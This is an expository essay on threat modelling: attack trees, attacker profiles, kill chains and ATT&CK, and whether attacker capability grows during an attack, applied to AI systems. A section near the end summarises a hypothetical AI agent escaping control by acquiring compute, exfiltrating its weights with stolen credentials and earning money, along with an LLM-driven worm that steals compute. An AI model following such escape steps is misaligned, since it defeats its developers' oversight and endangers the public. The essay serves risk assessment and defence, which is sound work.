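# Static attack trees and dynamic threat models: fixed or changing attacker capability in assessing AI systems

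## What a threat model says about the attacker

A threat model describes how an attacker could cause a particular harm, including who the attacker is, which steps lead to the harm, and what each step requires. Security engineers have long written threat models for computer networks, bank cards and power grids, and AI developers now write them for AI systems that could carry out an attack or help a person do so. Threat models differ in how they treat the attacker's ability. A static model, such as most attack trees (diagrams that break an attacker's goal into subgoals), assigns the attacker one level of ability for the whole attack. In a dynamic model, a successful step can make the attacker better able to take later steps.

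### Threat actors and pathways

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* broadly, as any risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence of something, from a single piece of data to a whole environment. The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Threat Profile Development Guide* (2026), written for energy companies, is more concrete. In its opening example, an activist wants to make a political statement by stealing customer data. The activist sends emails carrying malicious software that exploits a recently published bug, which the company may not have patched, and then publishes the email addresses of key employees.

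The activist here is the threat actor, meaning whoever or whatever carries out the attack. The Department of Energy means individuals and groups. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also considers attacks by AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, and allows that the attacker directing such an agent may be another AI system. So a threat actor can be a person, a group or an AI system. When a person uses an AI system as a tool, the person is the threat actor, and the AI system is part of what that person brings to the attack.

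A pathway is a sequence of steps by which a threat actor could reach a given harm. The activist's steps are to write a convincing email, get an employee to open it, get the software to run, find the data and copy it out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the term "risk pathway modeling" more widely, because some AI risks, such as accidents, have no clear threat actor. Only pathways with a threat actor matter for questions about an attacker's ability.

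### What a test score leaves open

People who evaluate AI systems before release rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Companies and governments base consequential release decisions partly on such tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), although test conditions differ from real use. A score measures performance on the tasks in the test. If an AI system solves most of a set of hard programming problems, that result is relevant to writing the malicious software in the activist's pathway, but it is almost no evidence about whether an employee will open the email.

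*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a method that pairs each part of an attack with the most relevant test, such as a coding benchmark for the creation of malware. There was no suitable benchmark for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving help or access, so the first version of the work used one of two hacking benchmarks for every part of every attack. The paper acknowledges this limitation. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) likewise warns against reading the various cyber benchmarks as a common scale or as an estimate of how probable a real incident is.

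In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe how to turn a benchmark score into an estimate of risk. They object that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, which is only a source of risk. They instead multiply how often threat actors start a given attack, how likely the whole sequence of steps is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. To use invented figures, if 20 groups each make three attempts a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a success costs $2 million, the expected damage is $12 million a year. Murray and colleagues use the benchmark to estimate the individual terms. For each one, they ask experts a conditional question: if this benchmark task were the hardest the AI system could solve, how likely would an attacker using the system be to complete this step?

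Estimating the risk from an AI system requires specifying the attacker. The estimate for a cybercrime group with full access to the system would presumably be higher than the estimate for a bored teenager. Schneier (1999) made the same point about computer security in *Attack Trees*, writing that the word "security" has no meaning without the further question "Secure from whom?" Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, applies it to AI testing, arguing that nobody can reliably interpret a result without knowing which attacker the test represents, and that two laboratories that imagine different attackers may wrongly believe they are measuring the same risk.

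Zhang surveyed the published safety policies of twelve AI developers as of April 2026 and found little consistency in how they described attackers. Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing power. Other policies used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either weapons or cyber risks. This vagueness matters because an evaluator has to decide how often an AI system must succeed for a task to count as solved, such as once in five tries or once in a hundred, and the right threshold depends on how much time and money the attacker has.

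### Skill, knowledge, access and resources

In testing, "capability" usually means what an AI model can do. In a threat model, it should mean everything that determines whether an attacker can take a step. It helps to divide this into four parts, using a burglar as an example.

- Skill is what the attacker is able to do. A burglar who can pick locks has skill.
- Knowledge is the information the attacker holds. A burglar may know that the family is away until Sunday.
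- Access is being in a position to act on the target. A burglar who finds the key under a flowerpot gains access but no skill, and is as helpless as before at the next locked door.
- Resources are the means the attacker can draw on, such as money, time, tools and helpers. A burglar with a van and two friends can carry off a piano.

Other authors divide the same material differently. Schneier lists skill, access, risk aversion and money. Zhang uses six attributes, each with four or five levels. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), draft guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists factors that experts score to judge how much effort an attack on a chip card takes. These lists fit the four parts fairly well, though some of Zhang's attributes fit more than one part.

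| Part of capability | Schneier | Zhang | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Skill | Technical sophistication; the practical side of prior domain knowledge | Expertise |
| Knowledge | Not listed | The theoretical side of prior domain knowledge | Knowledge of the target |
| Access | Access | Operational infrastructure that depends on an insider position or institutional role | Access to the target; use of samples with known secrets |
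| Resources | Money | Organisational capacity; infrastructure the actor owns; financial capacity; time horizon | Equipment; elapsed time |

Risk aversion is not in the table because it affects whether an attacker wants to take a step, not whether the attacker is capable of it.

The boundary between skill and knowledge is the hardest to draw. As a rough test, something is knowledge if the attacker could pass it on in writing, which is true of an alarm code but not of a locksmith's touch. Zhang draws on research into weapons programmes that identified tacit knowledge, which no manual conveys, as a binding constraint. Despite its name, tacit knowledge counts as skill here. ENISA separates levels of expertise along similar lines. A "proficient" attacker can adjust settings as a user manual describes, while an "expert" can invent new attacks and adapt old ones.

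Knowledge can also take the place of skill. ENISA splits an attack on a chip card into two phases. In the first, someone works out how to break the card and writes a step-by-step script. In the second, a different attacker follows the script on another card. The second attacker may need less time and expertise, since the script records when and where to disturb the chip. If the first phase uncovers a master key that all the cards share, the second phase scores no points, because no difficulty remains. ENISA then adds the two phases into a single rating for the whole attack path. ENISA's guidance accounts for early work making later work easier, but the final rating doesn't show what the attacker holds after each step.

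### Whether a completed step can change the attacker

In a static threat model, the attacker's skill, knowledge, access and resources stay fixed from the first step to the last, while in a dynamic model a completed step can change them. For example, a burglar may be able to force a kitchen window but not open the steel door of the study. The study is safe under a static model, but under a dynamic model its safety depends on what is in the kitchen, because the key to the study may be there.

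Much established practice fixes the attacker's capability in advance. Under the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, the evaluator judges whether a product resists an attacker with one assumed level of "attack potential": Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High. Murray and colleagues make a related simplification when they divide a pathway into steps, avoiding steps whose different outcomes would send the attacker down different paths. This keeps the model simple enough for experts to estimate, which helps when data are scarce. It also makes it hard to represent an attacker whose later options depend on what happened earlier, such as a burglar who may or may not find a key in the kitchen.

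### Changes of plan, changes in the world and gains during an attack

Attackers and their circumstances change in several ways, and the word "dynamic" gets attached to all of them.

An attacker can change plan without becoming more capable. A burglar who finds the front door bolted may try the back door with the same tools and skill. *AgentSnare* (2026), a paper on defending websites against autonomous hacking agents, assumes an attacker of this type. The agent revises its strategy based on what it observes, but has a fixed budget of tool calls (requests to run a program or query a system). The case is less clear when the observation is itself useful, as a password would be. One way to decide is to ask whether the attacker could have taken the new step at the start, had it thought of it. The burglar could have tried the back door first, but an attacker can't use a password before learning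 it. An attacker who finds one has therefore done more than change plan, because it has gained knowledge and perhaps access.

Threats can also change over months and years. Schneier noted that the values in an attack tree shift as attacks become easier, and the Department of Energy remarks that the capabilities of threat actor groups change constantly. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) mathematically models one such process, in which new vulnerabilities keep appearing and each attracts a changing population of attackers until the defender repairs it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses language closer to the distinction between fixed and changing capability, since it replaces an adversary of fixed capability with one whose capability varies over time. That capability grows through investment and better AI models, in a long arms race between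 attackers and defenders. Analysts usually respond to this kind of change by revising the threat model. Gekker and colleagues expect today's threat models to go out of date as AI systems advance, and recommend keeping them as living documents. But an analyst can raise the attacker's assumed capability every year and still hold it constant within each attack.

The choice between a fixed and a changing attacker concerns only the gains that a threat actor makes during one attack, through the steps of that attack. Time scale alone is not enough to identify these gains. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) separates adaptation during an incident from learning across campaigns and from investment over months or years, but adaptation during an incident could mean either gaining a capability, such as a stolen key, or just changing the plan.

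### When the attacker is an AI system

Gains partway through an attack matter for any threat actor, but there are reasons to expect them to matter more for an AI system. Gekker and colleagues note that AI agents can work at machine speed, coordinate with copies of themselves and run thousands of probes in parallel. A human burglar who steals money still has to find, trust and train accomplices. If an AI system has its own model weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), it can use any computing power it gains to start another copy with the same skill, so gaining resources is nearly the same as gaining labour.

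Two recent threat models include gains of this kind. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), the attacker is a worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine) that uses a language model to plan. The language model runs on machines the worm has already taken over, so what the worm can do depends partly on the computing power it steals. The worm has no instructions to improve its own code or weights. Its resources can therefore grow while the skill built into the language model stays the same, and a threat model that rates ability on a single scale would not separate the two.

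*Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that escapes its developer's control. Over several weeks, the agent obtains extra computing power through legitimate-looking requests, uses compromised credentials to copy its weights to outside servers, and later buys more computing power with money it earns by reporting software bugs. Researchers who try to isolate the original find that copies are already running elsewhere. The scenario is an illustration, not evidence that any of this would work, but nearly every step gives the agent something it uses later.

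AI systems also start with unusual gaps. Gekker and colleagues observe that they have no physical presence, so without human help they cannot plug in a USB device, follow someone through a secure door or read a password in a notebook. Running more copies of a system would not close that gap, but a system with money might close it by paying a person to do the physical work. When an evaluator finds that an AI system cannot take a certain step, the finding describes the system's capability during the test. An inability argument uses such a gap to conclude that the system cannot cause the harm, so it also depends on the gap lasting until the attack reaches that step.

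## Attack trees and the fixed attacker profile

Attack trees split an attacker's goal into subgoals, down to single actions. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, trace the idea to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss introduced in 1991. These closely resemble the fault trees that safety engineers use to work out how a machine could fail. Salter and colleagues first used the name "attack tree" in 1998, and Schneier popularised the method in 1999.

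A fault tree has no attacker, so anyone who adapts the method to security has to decide how to represent one. Analysts have usually used a fixed set of values.

### Opening a safe

Schneier's main example is a tree for opening a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or install the safe badly so that it is easy to open later. Learning the combination splits into finding it written down and getting it from the owner. *Analysis of Attack Trees* (Kuipers, 2020) lists four ways to get it from the owner: threats, blackmail, bribery and eavesdropping. Eavesdropping requires both listening to a conversation and getting the owner to say the combination during it.

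The root at the top of the tree is the attacker's goal, and the leaves at the ends of the branches are single actions. Most of the nodes between them are OR nodes, where the attacker needs only one branch. Eavesdropping is an AND node, where the attacker needs every branch.

To use the tree, an analyst gives each leaf a value and works upwards. The simplest values are "possible" and "impossible". An OR node is possible if at least one of its branches is, and an AND node is possible only if all of its branches are. With Schneier's illustrative values, the two possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

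Costs pass up the tree in a similar way. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch, and an AND node takes the sum of its branches. If listening in costs $30,000 and steering the conversation costs $45,000 (both invented figures), eavesdropping costs $75,000. Schneier puts the bribe at $20,000, which makes it the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment. As a countermeasure, the safe's owner could give the person who knows the combination a raise, so that a bribe would cost $80,000. The cheapest attack of this kind would then cost $60,000, because the attacker could switch to threats.

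Such calculations can show that people are worrying about the wrong thing. Schneier drew a tree for reading email encrypted with PGP, a popular encryption program, and concluded that the length of the encryption key hardly mattered, because recording what the victim types is much easier than breaking the encryption, even with the shorter of the two keys people were comparing.

The same attack tree can serve for different attackers, but each can use different parts of it. Schneier therefore advises comparing the tree with the attacker's skill, access, money and tolerance of risk. Organised criminals, for example, can afford expensive attacks and may accept the risk of prison. Terrorists may be willing to die, while bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail.

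An attack tree can include some of the gains an attacker makes during an attack. Learning the combination is a gain in knowledge, and it is in the safe tree because Schneier thought of it in advance. But each leaf has a single value, whatever the attacker has already done. If the owner, under threat, revealed that a neighbour had a cutting torch, cutting the safe open would become easier, but its value in the tree would stay the same until the analyst changed it.

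### A tree as a set of attacks

In *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), Mauw and Oostdijk gave attack trees a mathematical definition, in which an attack is a collection of actions and a tree is a set of attacks. Their example of entering a building illegally contains three attacks: steal the key and open the door, force the lock and open the door, or pick the lock and open the door. Two trees that look different are equivalent if they contain the same attacks.

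This definition deliberately leaves out timing and causes. "Steal key, open door" and "open door, steal key" count as the same attack, although only the first would get an attacker into the building. A human reader understands that the stolen key opens the door, but the mathematics doesn't include the fact that the attacker now has it.

Leaving this out makes the calculations much easier. Mauw and Oostdijk show that an analyst can work upwards from the leaves, without listing every attack, as long as the rules for OR and AND nodes fit together in the way that addition and multiplication do, where a × (b + c) equals a × b + a × c. The cost rules pass this test: adding the cost of one action to the cheaper of two others gives the same answer as adding it to both and then taking the cheaper total. Budde and Stoelinga (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, give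 rules for several measures, including these:

| Measure | Value of an OR node | Value of an AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | Smallest branch | Sum of the branches |
| Lowest skill needed | Smallest branch | Largest branch |
| Highest chance of success | Largest branch | Product of the branches |
| Shortest time, steps done in parallel | Smallest branch | Largest branch |
| Shortest time, steps done one by one | Smallest branch | Sum of the branches |

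For skill, an AND node takes the largest value because an attacker who can manage the hardest step can presumably manage the others. The result is the minimum skill needed to complete the attack, if the attacker's skill stays the same throughout.

Calculating upwards through the tree can give the wrong answer when one action serves two purposes. In an example from Budde and Stoelinga, the attacker must do either *a* or *b*, and also either *b* or *c*. The costs are 3 for *a*, 1 for *b* and 4 for *c*. The upward calculation picks *b* for each half of the attack and counts its cost twice, giving a total of 2. The true minimum is 1, because doing *b* once is enough for both halves. Kuipers gives a more concrete example, in which hiring an expert helps the attacker both get into a secured system and use it.

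Budde and Stoelinga prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared actions is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the trees grow. The hired expert is one such shared element, because the attacker gains this resource once and uses it twice. Even an ordinary attack tree becomes harder to analyze when something gained in one branch also counts in another.

### Attacker profiles

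A leaf value such as "$10,000" or "20% likely to succeed" combines facts about the target and the attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a book section on attack trees, notes that its cost estimates assume an attacker who hires others to do the work. The costs might be very different for a skilled hacker working alone.

Pieters, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, in *TRESPASS*, describe an analyst who estimates a 20% chance of success, assuming an amateur attacker. The attacker then turns out to be a national security agency, and meanwhile the target has fixed some of its weaknesses. The analyst can't calculate the new probability from the old one. Pieters and colleagues therefore assign a difficulty to each step and put the attacker's properties in a separate profile, so the analyst can apply several profiles to one tree or reuse a profile across trees.

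The simplest way to combine a profile with a tree is a cut-off, where the attacker can take a step only if their skill at least equals its difficulty. Lenin, Willemson and Sari built a tool that works this way, described in *Attacker profiling in quantitative security assessment based on attack trees*. Its profiles contain a budget, a skill level from low to high, and an available time from seconds to days. The budget has to cover the total cost of an attack's steps, while the skill and time have to be enough for each step separately. The tool discards attacks that fail any of these tests. Lenin and colleagues argue that without a profile, the analysis assumes an overpowered attacker who can carry out every attack in the tree.

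Their tool then searches for the most profitable remaining attack, assuming that the attacker launches every step at once. No step finishes before another begins, so the attacker cannot gain anything partway through. The budget must also cover every step in advance, so stolen money cannot pay for a later one. Lenin and colleagues tested the tool's speed on randomly generated trees and found that using a profile added no significant computing time. They left validation on real cases to future work.

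A cut-off is crude when the attacker's skill falls just short. Pieters and colleagues also describe a logistic rule, which uses an S-shaped curve from Item Response Theory, a method that test designers use to relate a student's ability to the difficulty of an exam question. The chance of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If the attacker's skill equals the difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Each extra point of skill multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The chance depends only on the gap between skill and difficulty, so an attacker with skill 1 facing difficulty 2 has the same chance as one with skill 5 facing difficulty 6.

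The choice between the cut-off and the logistic curve can change which attack looks best. In an example from Pieters and colleagues, an attacker with skill 1 passes the cut-off for only one attack, which has two steps. On the logistic curve, these steps have success chances of 50% and 62%, so the attacker completes both 31% of the time. Cracking a password fails the cut-off, so a defender using only that rule would ignore it, but its 38% chance on the logistic curve makes it the attacker's best option.

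The logistic rule suits skill better than access. Its result never reaches zero, which is reasonable for an amateur who might get lucky. A cut-off is usually more accurate for access, because someone outside a building has no chance of plugging a USB device into a computer inside it, however easy that would be for someone next to the machine.

An analyst can also separate an attacker's skill from the attacker's investment. The analyst then treats skill as constant throughout the attack, while investment is the money or time the attacker chooses to put into each step. A thief with ten days might spend one on the fence and nine on the vault. More investment raises the chance of success, and Lenin and colleagues note that a less skilled attacker with enough time may do as well as a more skilled one in a hurry.

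The thief divides a fixed total of ten days among the steps, and nothing that happens at the fence can increase that total. Investment is dynamic only in the sense that it varies from step to step. An analyst can also let the attacker save money between attacks. This changes what the attacker has at the start of the next attack, but still leaves out anything the attacker gains during that attack.

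### A three-step example

A small example with invented numbers shows what a fixed profile implies. An attacker must complete three steps, A, B and C, and the attack fails if any of them fails. The steps have difficulties of 1, 2 and 4. The attacker has skill 1 and gets one attempt at each step. The logistic rule gives these chances:

| Step | Difficulty | Skill minus difficulty | Chance of success |
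|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 2 | −1 | 27% |
| C | 4 | −3 | 4.7% |
| All three | | | 0.64% |

The last row is the product of the other three, so the whole attack succeeds about once in 157 attempts. Multiplying the chances assumes the steps are independent, meaning success at one does not change the chance of success at another. Pieters and colleagues make the same assumption when they multiply two chances of 20% to get 4%.

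Most of the protection comes from step C. The attacker gets through both A and B about 13% of the time, but then fails at C roughly 95% of the time. With a cut-off instead of the logistic curve, the attack would be impossible, because the attacker's skill is enough only for A. The whole attack would then require a skill of at least 4, the difficulty of C.

These results are sensitive to the attacker's profile. An attacker with skill 2 from the start would have chances of 73%, 50% and 12% at the three steps, and would complete all three 4.4% of the time. The extra point of skill makes the attack nearly seven times as likely to succeed. An attacker with skill 1 cannot gain that point by completing step A, and has the same 4.7% chance at step C as someone who has done nothing beforehand.

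### Dynamic attack trees

In attack tree research, "dynamic" has its own meaning. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, call an attack tree dynamic if it contains a sequential AND node, whose branches the attacker must complete in a fixed order. In an example from Kuipers, a burglar entering a house must open a window before climbing through it. Kordy and colleagues use the clearer term "sequential" for methods that can represent order or timing.

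The order of steps affects how long an attack takes. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2021), in *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming*, analyse a bank robbery in which the robbers must break in, then open the safe, then escape. Breaking in takes 1.00 units of time, cutting the safe open takes 0.67, and escaping takes 0.20. Looking for the key and the combination instead of cutting the safe open is slower, so the fastest robbery takes 1.87 units. If the robbers could do all three steps at once, it would take 1.00.

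Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga note that ordered and unordered AND nodes behave identically for cost, probability and skill. Budde and Stoelinga explain why with the example of a pickpocket who must walk next to the victim (skill 10) and then needs either very fast fingers (skill 42) or a lucky traffic accident (skill 0). The minimum skill needed is 10, for the route that relies on luck. Budde and Stoelinga call minimum skill "oblivious of sequential order" because waiting for other tasks does not change how much skill a task requires.

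That is a reasonable claim about the task, but less reasonable about the attacker, who may improve while completing the earlier tasks. Budde and Stoelinga avoid this complication in their example by describing fast fingers as an "inherent attacker flair that is always present". A pickpocket who gets quicker with practice would need a different model.

If A must come before B, and B before C, the three-step example becomes a dynamic attack tree, but the chance of success is still 0.64% and the lowest skill needed is still 4. Reversing the order changes neither figure. An attacker who had to begin with C would usually fail sooner, and might save time and money, but would be just as likely to succeed. Order would affect the chance of success if completing A raised the attacker's skill. A dynamic attack tree can therefore be a static threat model, with an attacker whose skill never improves.

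### Strengths of attack trees

Attack trees are still in regular use. The GDS Way's *Threat modelling*, a UK government guide for teams that build digital services, recommends workshops where teams draw attack trees for their own services. *Quantifying the Risk of Software Attacks Using Formal Verification* (2026) describes Quac, a tool that generates attack trees automatically and then passes values up each tree in the usual way.

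Attack trees are popular partly because people can read them. *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (2024) tested a version that also shows the defender's countermeasures. Of the 25 participants, 80% had no previous training in the method. They gave it an average ease-of-use rating of 4.18, and the highest individual rating was 5. They understood the diagrams better than they could apply them. The participants were computer science students, professors and researchers who happened to be available, so the study is weak evidence about how well a company director or a government official would cope.

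Calculations on attack trees are also fast. According to Budde and Stoelinga, if no action appears more than once in the tree, computing time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes. Kordy and colleagues contrast attack trees with more general models that are prone to "state space explosion", where the number of possible situations multiplies as the model grows. Recording ten yes-or-no facts about an attack, such as whether the attacker has a certain password, gives 1,024 possible situations. An ordinary attack tree avoids this problem because it doesn't record such facts.

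Analysts can also reuse trees. Schneier's PGP tree can become one branch of a larger tree for reading someone's messages, and whoever draws the larger tree needs only the value at the root of the smaller one. This saves a lot of work, but the root value leaves out how the attacker succeeded and what else they gained. An attacker who read the email by recording the victim's typing may also have the victim's other passwords, which could make the rest of the larger attack easier.

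Finally, other people can check an attack tree. Schneier recommends giving a draft to someone else, who adds any missing attacks, and repeating this for several months if necessary. Checking is harder when the labels are vague. Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *An ontological lens on attack trees*, found a published tree with nodes labelled only "Database" and "Workstation", so a reviewer has to guess what the attacker does to them. Companies usually keep their attack trees confidential, so outside reviewers never see many of them. For the same reason, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga had to test their method on 2,400 synthetic trees.

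When a tree and its attacker profile are both public, people can easily see where they disagree about the attacker. A reviewer who thinks skill 1 is too low for the three-step attack can substitute skill 2, and the two sides can then debate whether 0.64% or 4.4% is the better estimate.

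## Kill chains and models built from stages

An attack tree sets out alternative attacks, while a kill chain follows one attack through a series of phases, each of which must succeed before the next can begin. A kill chain could be drawn in an attack tree as a single AND node whose branches must be completed in a fixed order.

The best-known kill chain comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011) by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, who worked for the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. They adapted the idea from US military doctrine, which divides an attack on a target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Military planners call this a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. In the computer version, the defender tries to stop an intruder from completing the chain. Lockheed Martin was worried about "advanced persistent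 threats", meaning trained and well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal sensitive information.

### The seven phases

Hutchins and colleagues define each phase by what the intruder does. The last column below adds what the intruder has once the phase succeeds.

| Phase | What the intruder does | What the intruder then has |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | Names, email addresses, facts about the target's technology |
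| Weaponization | Packs remote-control software together with an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | A file ready to send |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the target, often by email | A file inside the target's network |
| Exploitation | Triggers the code through a software flaw or by tricking a user | Code running on one machine |
| Installation | Installs a backdoor | A lasting presence on that machine |
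| Command and control | Connects the machine to an outside server | Direct control of the machine |
| Actions on objectives | Steals or damages data, or moves on to other machines | The goal, or a base for a further attack |

Each phase of a kill chain gives the intruder some knowledge, access or resource, but in the model these gains count only as conditions for moving to the next phase. An intruder who has found five email addresses and one who has found the whole staff directory have both completed reconnaissance, and the later phases of the model are the same for both.

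The last phase fits the chain least well. Some intruders want the first machine only as a "hop point" from which to break into others on the same network. Their next intrusion starts inside the network, where delivery may be much easier and some reconnaissance is already done. An analyst can draw a second chain for that intrusion, but has to work out separately how much the first intrusion helped.

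### What breaking one link achieves

Hutchins and colleagues write that in a kill chain "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". This follows from the definition, since an attempt that needs all seven phases fails if any one of them does. If an intruder has an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each phase, the whole attempt succeeds 21% of the time. If the defender cuts the chance at any one phase to 10%, the total falls to 2.6%.

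The claim covers a single attempt. If nothing changes between attempts, an intruder with a 21% chance of success each time has about a 50% chance of getting through at least once in three tries. Hutchins and colleagues expect persistent groups to try repeatedly, so the defence they propose depends on what happens between attempts.

They also want defenders to catch intruders as early in the chain as possible. A defender who finds an intruder at the command and control phase can assume that the five earlier phases succeeded, and has to reconstruct them to block them next time. An intruder's position in the chain is therefore a rough record of what the intruder has done so far.

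### The defender learns more than the intruder

In the Lockheed Martin account, the defender does most of the learning. Each attempted intrusion leaves indicators, such as an email address, a server or a distinctive piece of code. Defenders add these to their filters and also study the phases that a blocked attempt never reached, to see what would have happened. Intruders have to reuse tools and servers to keep their costs down, so each attempt reveals something about the next. The defender aims to lower the intruder's chance of success with every attempt.

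Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempted intrusions at their own company in March 2009. On 3 March, five employees received an email about an aerospace conference, with a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had announced but not yet patched. A similar email about a missile defence conference arrived the next day, with the same exploit and the same sender address. The email on 23 March had a very different subject, "Celebrities Without Makeup", and carried a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to both Microsoft and the defenders. But the intruders had connected to their email service from the same internet address as in the second attempt, and the file contained the same backdoor. The defenders blocked all three attempts before the seventh phase.

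The intruders changed too. By the third attempt they were using a much better exploit, and according to the paper, such groups adjust after each success or failure. But nothing in the case suggests that they got the new exploit from the first two attempts. They may have had it all along or obtained it elsewhere. Either way, the change came between attempts, and the chain for each attempt still has an intruder with fixed capability.

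The defenders chose this single case from their own records, and they won, so it is evidence that a defender can learn faster than an intruder but not of how often that happens. The argument also assumes that reusing tools and servers is easier for an intruder than replacing them. An AI system that could write a new backdoor and set up new servers for every attempt with little effort would leave fewer repeated indicators for defenders to find.

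### MITRE ATT&CK names the gains

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what attackers have done in real intrusions, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It contains *tactics*, which are an attacker's intermediate goals, and *techniques*, which are ways of reaching them. *How hard can it be?* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2024) counts 14 tactics and about 600 techniques in the version it used. The tactics are only partly ordered. Reconnaissance usually comes early and exfiltration (copying data out) usually comes late, but an attacker may return many times to the tactics in between.

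Several tactics consist of gaining something for later use:

- Resource development adds resources, such as tools and rented servers.
- Reconnaissance and discovery add knowledge, from outside the target's network and from inside it.
- Credential access adds passwords and keys, which are knowledge that can open up access.
- Privilege escalation adds access, by getting higher permissions on a system.
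- Lateral movement also adds access, by getting from one machine to others.

None of the 14 tactics represents an attacker becoming more skilled. That makes sense because the catalogue was built from traces on computers, where investigators can find a stolen password much more easily than an improvement in someone's ability.

ATT&CK is better suited than the kill chain to describing an attacker who gains new means partway through an attack, but it doesn't quantify how those means affect the rest of it. An entry can record that intruders escalated their privileges, and a description can mention what they did next. An analyst who wants to know how much a stolen administrator password helps with later steps has to model that effect separately.

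### Turning recorded campaigns into attack trees

Nicoletti and colleagues built a tool that turns any campaign in ATT&CK into an attack tree and scores it. They applied it to all 23 campaigns against business networks then in the catalogue.

The tool sets each leaf's probability according to how often attackers have used that technique. For each tactic, it divides the number of recorded uses of the technique by the number of recorded uses of all techniques for that tactic. If campaigns achieved a tactic with technique X twice and technique Y once, X gets a probability of two thirds and Y gets one third.

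ATT&CK lists the techniques used in a campaign but not which of them the attackers needed, so the tool offers three versions of each tree. In the "easy" version, the attacker needs only one technique per tactic. In the "hard" version, the attacker must succeed at every technique and every subtechnique (a more specific way of carrying out a technique). The "default" version requires every main technique, but any one of its recorded subtechniques is enough. The tool multiplies the probabilities along the most likely successful attack and takes the negative logarithm to get a "security index", which is higher when the attack is less likely.

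The researchers also built trees by hand for two espionage campaigns, Wocao and Dream Job, as a comparison:

| Version of the tree | Wocao | Dream Job |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 24.51 | 26.48 |
| Default | 184.02 | 128.96 |
| Hard | 317.45 | 192.10 |
| Built by hand | 207.61 | 180.29 |

These figures make no sense as chances of success. An index of 24.51 corresponds to a probability of about one in 44 billion, yet it comes from the easy version of the tree for a campaign that took place. The leaf values measure how popular a technique is, which may not match how often it works. Nicoletti and colleagues say that the index is useful only for ranking campaigns. Even the ranking depends on the version of the tree, since 50 of the 253 possible pairs of campaigns, including the pair Wocao and Dream Job, change order between the easy and hard versions.

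The Wocao campaign also shows how an attack tree can misplace capabilities that attackers gain partway through. According to ATT&CK, the intruders found some account credentials during the intrusion and used them to move between machines and escalate their privileges. ATT&CK also lists these types of account under initial access. The researchers removed them from that branch when they built their tree by hand, because the intruders could not have got in with passwords they had not yet found. The automatically generated trees follow ATT&CK's list and keep them there.

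Recording what a user types causes a similar problem, because the intruders used it both to get credentials and to collect data. The default tree contains this action twice and requires it to succeed both times, which makes the attack look less likely than in the tree built by hand, where the action appears once and feeds both branches. In both cases, a person who had read the incident report could correct the tree's structure, but the leaf values would still be fixed.

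The top node of the default version requires the tactics to occur in sequence but, as in other dynamic attack trees, their order does not affect the probability. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the whole tree and all its probabilities from the start, and picks the best route. Nicoletti and colleagues describe this as a safe upper bound on known attacker capabilities. The attacker does not become more capable as the attack proceeds.

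### Which phases cost the most, and what AI changes

Google DeepMind used the Lockheed Martin kill chain to decide which abilities to test in AI models. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main danger is that AI could make attacks much cheaper. If finding a new software flaw takes an expert months, few groups can afford it, but many more could if an AI system did most of the work. The researchers therefore looked for the phases where attackers spend the most.

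The researchers chose 13 attacks from 2010 onwards that had, or could have had, very severe effects, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the 2013 theft of data from the retailer Target. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat each phase. To make the estimates comparable, they all imagined the same attacker, a Google security expert of median skill working without AI. The researchers converted the estimated working days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year. They defined a bottleneck as any phase that accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

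| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

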